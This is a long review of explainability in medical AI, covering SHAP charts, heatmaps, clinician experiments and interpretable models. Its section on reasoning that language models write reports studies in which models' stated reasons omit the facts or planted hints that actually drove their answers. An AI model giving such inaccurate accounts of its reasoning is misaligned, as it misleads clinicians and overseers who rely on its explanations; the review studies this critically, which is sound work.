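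A heatmap can be useful even when its overlap score is low. If a box covers 10% of an X-ray and a heatmap covers 40%, including the whole box, the score is 25%, but a radiologist would still know roughly where to look. Xiong and colleagues converted the heatmaps into boxes, which loses detail. They also note that most of the methods were designed for simpler models and transfer poorly to ones that generate text, so Grad-CAM may do better on an ordinary X-ray classifier.

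The researchers propose their own method, MedFocus, which covers one anatomical region at a time and records how much less likely the original answer becomes. It scored 54%, 15% and 33%. Part of its advantage may come from its similarity to the test, since the researchers also selected the cases by altering regions of the image. The result is still a reasonable sign that heatmaps can improve when developers build them around what the model responds to.

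### Reasoning that a model writes itself

A large language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent medical prose, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. SHAP and Grad-CAM at least calculate their results from the model's outputs or internal values, whereas a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Models often write out their reasoning step by step before answering, called a chain of thought. The answer may depend on that text, or the model may have reached an answer early and then generated reasons to fit it.

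*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the reasons language models gave for their answers matched the facts that affected those answers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions styled on US medical licensing exams. A second language model listed the facts in each case and rewrote the question, removing one fact at a time. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version to separate the effect of a missing fact from the normal variation in a model's answers. They then compared each fact's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

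The correlation between how much facts influenced the models and how much the models cited them was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. It would have been 1 if the models had cited facts in proportion to their influence. With only 30 questions, the estimates are too imprecise to rank the models. For Claude, the 90% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.59.

One of the cases shows what a low score can mean. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. The question is which long-term treatment is best. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects, so a doctor checking that explanation would have examined the wrong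 facts.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, which are later models but all now more than a year old. For each of 100 MedQA questions, the models gave up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

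This does not mean that 90% of the reasons were false. If a fever and a stiff neck each point to meningitis, a model might use both and still reach the same answer after losing either one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and treat this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. This result is weak because each model had at most 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three.

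A larger experiment has similar difficulties. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 MedQA questions and removed the clinical concepts that the models had cited. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers through shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that correct answers tend to be supported by several clues, so removing one is less likely to change the answer.

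Some of the changes may also have been unrelated to the removal. When Bolla and colleagues repeated unaltered questions ten times, the share of matching answers ranged from 73% to 96% across the models. A model that answers the same question inconsistently will sometimes change its answer by chance after a removal, which could make its explanation look more faithful than it is.

In another test, which is easier to interpret, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint had clearly influenced most of these answers, but Claude's explanations mentioned it in only about half of the cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a related study of chest X-ray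 questions, in which cues in the text, such as a made-up radiologist's opinion, shifted the explanations more than cues in the image.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. If the hint changes the reasoning, which then determines the answer, the text might be incomplete but not false. The paper tested this idea with small open models and non-medical questions. The distinction is fair for researchers studying how models work, but a doctor would still need to know about the omission. If a referral letter suggests a viral infection and the model agrees, an explanation that lists only the patient's symptoms makes the model's answer look like an independent second opinion.

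These experiments used exam questions with a fixed set of answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing solution for medicine, but notes that it is small and that nobody has extended it to free-text answers or to patients followed over time. A hospital that uses a language model to summarize a patient's stay and recommend treatment would be relying on a kind of written reasoning that these tests do not cover.

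## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation can do good if it is accurate or harm if it is misleading, but only if it affects what clinicians decide. Researchers have studied this effect by comparing the decisions clinicians make when shown a model's advice with and without an explanation.

These experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether clinicians like the explanation, and trust is whether they say they believe the model. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice, and accuracy is how often their final decision is right. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve because it requires clinicians to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

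### Satisfaction and trust

Clinicians often like explanations, sometimes without understanding them. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals praised the layout of SHAP charts and how quickly they could read them, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. For *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP charts and generally found them understandable and potentially helpful. The paper warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit, and the same caution applies to the ImmunoScore ratings.

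Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors made prescribing decisions for sepsis with suggestions from an AI system. On average, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the suggestions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) also found no correlation between how useful physicians said the explanations were and how much attention they gave them.

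*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten studies that had measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. Five reported more trust, three reported no effect, and in two the result depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. The reviewers considered the risk of bias at least moderate in all ten. One study had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The largest was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, which recorded their intentions rather than their actions.

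The tally of five, three and two depends on what counts as trust. The reviewers put *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) among the studies with no effect, because explanations barely changed physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. But the explanations also significantly raised a rating of the advice that partly measured how much physicians trusted its source.

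### Following more advice, right and wrong

More trust in a model is good only if its recommendations are reliable. Suppose a model makes recommendations for 100 patients, and nurses follow 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. If the model is right for 80 of the patients, the nurses follow 8 more correct recommendations and 2 more wrong ones. If it is right for only 40, they follow 4 more correct recommendations and 6 more wrong ones.

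An explanation that improved appropriate reliance might instead raise acceptance of right advice by 10 points and lower acceptance of wrong advice by 10.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right for 80 patients** | | |
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Explanation raises acceptance of all advice | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Explanation improves appropriate reliance | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
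| **Model right for 40 patients** | | |
| No explanation | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 |
| Explanation raises acceptance of all advice | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 |
| Explanation improves appropriate reliance | 32 of 40 | 36 of 60 |

Following 8 more correct recommendations and 2 more wrong ones would cause net harm if following a wrong recommendation did five times as much harm as missing a correct one.

A 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* measured acceptance directly. It compared a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. The main measure was the weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

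weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a nurse first puts the 68-year-old woman's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and changes hers to 25%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

Among senior faculty, the average weight of advice, which measures how far doctors moved towards the model's estimate, was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation as well. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then to 0.73, so most of their increase came with the clinical interpretation. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose too. These large effects suggest that a SHAP chart persuades doctors more when it comes with an interpretation in clinical terms. But the weight of advice doesn't show whether doctors were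 right to move towards the model, which depends on whether its estimate was better than theirs.

One study in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues examined how 41 physicians and pharmacists made decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the gains and losses separately. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. All participants saw its prediction and confidence level. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language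 model, GPT-4V. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without the model.

| What participants saw | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

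Each type of explanation was associated with a larger gain when the model was right and a larger loss when it was wrong. The overall differences between the four displays could be due to chance, but the extra loss from written explanations of wrong predictions was statistically significant.

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. If p is the share of cases the model gets right, the two effects cancel out when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so the explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would follow a worse model just as readily, though they might notice its mistakes.

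Xu and colleagues also tested whether people should make their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Participants tended to defer to the model more when they saw its prediction first, but among lay people this increase was not statistically significant, and final accuracy was about the same in either order. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, which is sensible and takes little effort, but this experiment is only modest evidence for it.

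### What the explanation adds to the advice

A model's predictions can change clinicians' decisions a great deal without any explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to use ultrasound images to estimate how far along pregnancies were. Predictions alone reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Comparing unaided sonographers only with sonographers who had both predictions and explanations would have made this improvement look like an effect of the explanations.

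The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment that measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the model's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans unaided, then with the prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of about 50 studies as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

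An experiment by Gaube and colleagues provides some of the better evidence in favour of explanations. They gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with a written diagnosis and added arrows pointing to the relevant area in half of the cases. Internal and emergency medicine physicians were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with the arrows. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which could have been chance, but they had less room to improve because most of their diagnoses were already correct. Doctors without radiology training often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends, so a gain of 5.7 points could matter.

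However, the written diagnosis was always correct, and the researchers counted physicians as accurate whenever they agreed with it. The result therefore shows that arrows made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but not whether they judged the advice better or were just more willing to agree. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that these participants would have failed too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice, so it has the same limitation.

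The arrows were also unusually good. A senior radiologist had written the diagnoses and placed the arrows, although the researchers told about half the participants that the advice came from an AI system. The experiment is evidence that accurate annotations can help doctors who are not radiologists. A Grad-CAM heatmap that marks the wrong part of the lung might not help them.

The evidence on melanoma is mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a model explained its diagnoses using features that dermatologists already look for. This increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy, compared with the same kind of support without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports improved accuracy.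 Explanations that use a specialty's own criteria may therefore be more useful than a plain heatmap, but these two studies do not settle the question.

### When the advice is wrong

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that clinicians will use them to catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians do this, using 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including the patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each case was to be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

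Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model.

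Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 of the lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have made no difference or reversed more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have reversed all of it.

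Faithfulness does not seem to have been the main problem. In a University of Michigan example, the heatmap for a pneumonia prediction highlighted bones instead of the lungs because the model was responding to signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A heatmap like this should in theory expose a bad model, as the highlighted eyeball did in CHAI's example of a brain scan, but the clinicians first had to notice the bones, realize that the model was tracking age, and then discount a prediction that might have seemed reasonable for an elderly patient.

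In the 2024 eye-tracking study, physicians paid more attention to an AI system's recommendation when it was unsafe, so they probably noticed that something was wrong. But they did not pay noticeably more attention to any of the four types of explanation. They may have checked the recommendation against the patient's data or their own knowledge instead, which would be reasonable and might help explain why explanations fail to help.

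Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy much less than lay people's. In their second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. The model's advice was right for about 79% of the photographs. It raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy.

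The researchers interpret this as resilience, but the difficulty of the task may explain part of it. Without the model, only 11.5% of the doctors' first diagnoses were correct. If they were about that accurate on the photographs the model got wrong, following every wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points. The lay people started at nearly 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

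Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from difficulty, and found a higher proportion of "deferential" participants than among the doctors. They counted people as deferential if they were right only when the model was right, which includes anyone who rejected the model's wrong advice but then gave a different wrong diagnosis. Students probably do this more often because they know less dermatology. Expertise may well protect doctors from bad advice, but these comparisons are weaker evidence for that than they first appear.

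Explanations did not clearly improve the doctors' diagnoses. Doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant in the preprint (p = 0.268). HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine*, states that clinicians performed best without an explanation, which is true of the averages.

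The written explanations had one benefit. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without the model. Doctors who are less confident when they are likely to be wrong know better when to order another test or ask a colleague.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including trainees and physicians from other specialties, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The advice was correct 80% of the time. Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect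 advice.

The mix of cases may explain part of this result. If advice on 50 scans is right 80% of the time, it is right for 40 scans and wrong for 10. Readers who rejected 15% of the right advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make 6 errors of the first kind and 4 of the second. Rejecting right advice would then cause more errors, even though readers were much more likely to err when the advice was wrong.

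Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. The comparison with no AI measures the combined effect of the prediction and the annotations, so it does not show how much the annotations contributed. Readers rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the prediction alone.

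*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) also suggests that ignoring a good model can lead to wrong diagnoses. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499. They accepted the model's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104 and were wrong in 71, although the model may have been wrong in some of those 71 too.

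These results are the best argument for persuasive explanations. If a model is usually right and doctors are too sceptical of it, an explanation that makes them more likely to accept all its advice could help patients, even if it has little to do with how the model works. Such an explanation would be like the highlighted words in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, except that it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The hospital would need to know that the model was accurate for its own patients, and the explanation would become harmful if that accuracy dropped.

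### Telling clinicians where the model is reliable

An alternative is to tell clinicians when the model tends to be right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Showing participants how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the system was confident but wrong, although they did not report understanding it any better. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

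The abstract describes the 272 people only as "participants" and doesn't state whether any were clinicians. The paper applies the findings to physicians, but an experiment with lay people would be much weaker evidence about what happens in a hospital. Xu and colleagues found a difference between lay people and doctors in their experiments, which is a good reason not to assume that the two groups respond the same way.

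For the woman with a suspected infection, this kind of information might be a line below her 30% risk. Suppose the sepsis model's alerts are correct for 80% of all patients, but she has kidney failure, and they were correct for only 28 of the last 50 patients with kidney failure (56%). That would give the nurse a reason to be cautious that neither the overall figure nor a bar for lactate could give her. It is also closer to what the clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted when they asked how certain the model was.

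Local figures also have problems. With 28 correct alerts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the nurse could not tell whether the model was worse than a coin toss or fairly reliable. The hospital would also have to decide which patients count as similar. Grouping the woman with patients of her age might produce a much better figure than grouping her with kidney patients, so developers would have another choice that could change the message. The hospital would also need to find out what happened to earlier patients, including those whom staff treated because of an alert.

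## Whether to drop explanations or build interpretable models instead

Some critics of post-hoc explanations think trust should rest on evidence of how well a model performs, not on an explanation of how it works. For example, a nurse could be told how often the sepsis model was right for similar patients. Other critics want hospitals to use models whose workings people can read. Both groups doubt that better tests of SHAP charts and heatmaps should be the main remedy.

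### Trust based on validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when clinicians use them for individual patients. They instead recommend rigorous internal validation (on new patients from the same source as the training data) and external validation (on patients from elsewhere). They also caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

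Validation is a more direct way than explanation to answer many questions about a model. If a hospital worries that its sepsis model misses more cases in older patients, it can count the missed cases in each age group. A SHAP chart could show a tiny bar for age even if the model missed twice as many cases among patients over 80.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) also calls for impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together. It warns that readers find it hard not to treat explanations as causal. A doctor may then trust a model because its chart confirms a belief, or reject a good model because the chart conflicts with medical knowledge. For example, doctors could reject the kidney disease model that Carriero and colleagues simulated, because of its result for age.

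Supporters of this position often compare opaque models with treatments whose mechanism nobody understands. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe this comparison and then argue against it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. The philosopher Alex John London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

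Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, places London's argument in the tradition of evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomized trials above expert opinion and laboratory evidence about mechanisms. *OASIS +*, a paper on predicting deaths in hospital, concludes that models should meet the same standard as medicines, so hospitals should adopt a model if patients in a prospective trial do better when doctors have its results.

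Few opaque models meet that standard. Doctors can accept lithium without knowing how it works because trials have measured its effect on patients, but researchers tested the *E. coli* model only on past records. AUC measures the quality of predictions, not what happens to patients, so a high AUC is not equivalent to a successful drug trial.

### What validation can miss

Even a good trial covers only the hospitals and years in which it took place. Grote argues that this matters more for models than for drugs. A drug's effect often carries over to ordinary care if the patients in the trial were representative, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. For example, a model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

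A model can also fail when hospital practice changes. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes an earlier version of Epic's commercial sepsis model, which relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Suppose the emergency department's model relies on lactate orders in this way, and the hospital then starts ordering lactate for every patient with a fever. An order no longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the share of sepsis cases the model catches falls from 80% to 65%.

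The hospital could discover this by continuing to validate the model, but it would need about 60 sepsis cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If it treats ten such patients a month, that would take six months, during which the model would miss about nine patients it would have caught before.

Someone who knew the model relied on test orders could have predicted the problem before the policy changed. This is a good argument for understanding a model but a weaker one for using SHAP charts, since an unfaithful chart would not have shown that reliance. Grote also accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings.

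Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object that hospitals do not have to choose between validation and explanation. They also question the comparison with drugs, since medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. Trials are also slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to discard implausible models before starting one.

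Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that a less accurate interpretable model can sometimes produce better outcomes, because clinicians may ignore a black box they do not understand. In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone are right for 70% of patients, and they are as likely to follow a model's advice when it is wrong as when it is right. A black box is right for 90% of patients, but the doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable model is right for 86%, and they follow it 80% of the time.

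Black box: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

Interpretable model: 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 70% = 82.8%

The less accurate model does better here only because doctors follow it much more often. If they followed it less than 62.5% of the time, the black box would do better.

Hatherley and colleagues support their argument with research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm even after seeing it perform well, particularly if they find it opaque. This research makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't establish that doctors would follow an interpretable model more often, or that they would follow it when it was right. Explanations have often made people accept good and bad advice alike, and an interpretable model could do the same. Grote cites research in which people had too much information to take in and struggled to notice errors even in quite simple models. An impact study comparing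 both kinds of model in use would answer the question for a given task.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project behind the best-known argument for interpretable models. Several institutions were developing models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

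The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The team asked the doctors about this, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients' risk low.

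The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

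Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model called a GA2M (generalized additive model with pairwise interactions). It calculates a patient's risk as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- p is the predicted probability of death, and log is the natural logarithm.
- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient.
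- fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount that input j adds or subtracts. The model learns a curve for each input, which a person can view as a graph.
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is an extra amount for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a person can view as a heatmap.

The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Suppose a patient's other terms cancel out, leaving only the baseline of −2.2 (a 10% risk) and an asthma term of −0.4. The total is −2.6, and the predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.6), or about 7%. If doctors change the asthma term to +0.4, the rest of the model stays the same, and this patient's total rises to −1.8 and the predicted risk to about 14%.

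In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) advised developers to keep suspicious inputs during training and edit their terms in the model afterwards. If developers removed asthma before training, related inputs such as chronic lung disease could absorb part of its effect, making it harder to find.

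This case is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on validation alone. As Caruana points out, the asthma pattern makes a model more accurate on the test patients because they received the same care as the training patients. The pattern would also improve accuracy in external validation if the second hospital sent people with asthma to intensive care. A randomized trial could have exposed the danger, but only by sending some patients with asthma home.

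The case is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations, because a SHAP chart of the neural network might also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and the doctors could have reacted the same way. The interpretable model's clearer advantage was that they could repair one term and see exactly what they had changed.

Even then, someone has to choose the new value using medical knowledge, because the data contain little information about how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who do not receive intensive care. Caruana and colleagues describe how to edit the model but did not test an edited version on patients. Caruana considers the original model a good one for a health insurer, which would want to predict deaths under the care that patients usually receive.

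### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either the explanation or the model. That conclusion is too strong, since clinicians routinely use imperfect tests. But clinicians usually have some idea of a test's error rate, and few clinical papers report one for their explanations.

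Rudin also points out that people often have information the model lacks. Suppose the 68-year-old woman had chemotherapy last week, and the sepsis model has no input for it. The nurse can see that a readable score leaves out chemotherapy and can treat the result as too low. With an opaque model, she cannot easily tell whether another input, such as a low white cell count, has already raised the risk estimate for the same reason.

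Readable models can be hard to build well. A program that adds rules one at a time may end up with 200 when five would do. Rudin describes programs that search for the best short model by minimizing

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is the accuracy that the researchers would give up to make the model one rule shorter. Suppose a model with five rules misclassifies 12% of patients and one with 20 rules misclassifies 10%. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the program prefers five rules. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.125 and 0.12, so it prefers 20.

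Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields because researchers often find that very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data. If many good models exist, at least one of them is probably simple. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that such a model is likely to exist.

When many different models perform well, SHAP rankings become unstable, and researchers could be left with several readable models that use different inputs for the same patients. A readable model also would not show which inputs cause the disease, and Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their graphs as causal.

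### The cost in accuracy

Many researchers assume that interpretable models are less accurate. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, for example, describes high performance in complex models as typically coming with a loss of transparency. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is inevitable, especially for tables of meaningful inputs such as age and laboratory results. Caruana and colleagues regard the trade-off as real for older methods such as logistic regression, but found that newer interpretable models could largely avoid it. The table shows the AUC of each model in their two studies.

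| Model | Interpretable | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M was the best model for pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them about level with the GA2M. A team that compared its black box only with logistic regression could therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

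The readmission model is interpretable only in a loose sense, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing doctors the terms that matter most for each patient, usually fewer than 100. The resulting display looks much like a SHAP chart, but its numbers are the ones the model adds up to make its prediction.

More recent studies also suggest that interpretable models often lose little performance on tabular data, although none was designed to measure this. Logistic regression came close to the best model in the *E. coli* study and easily beat the neural network in the arthritis study. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that machine-learning models for *Candida* bloodstream infections performed about as well as classical risk scores. But the gap of 0.09 in the pneumonia project shows that the loss can be large, so researchers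 need to measure it for each task.

Researchers can also use what they learn from a readable model to improve the data. In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) notes that many of the AI devices authorized in the US are black boxes, possibly because such models perform better on images and genetic data. Grote doubts that a decision tree could replace a very accurate image model and is more hopeful about neural networks with interpretable parts.

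One such design compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are typical examples the network picked out during training, and adds up the similarities to reach a prediction. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but the main example is identifying birds. Grote describes a version for mammograms by Barnett and colleagues (2021), which learned partly from radiologists' markings of the edges of growths. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote found no clear comparison with an unrestricted network, so it is unclear whether making the network interpretable reduced its accuracy. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist can see which prototype it matched but not necessarily which feature produced the match.

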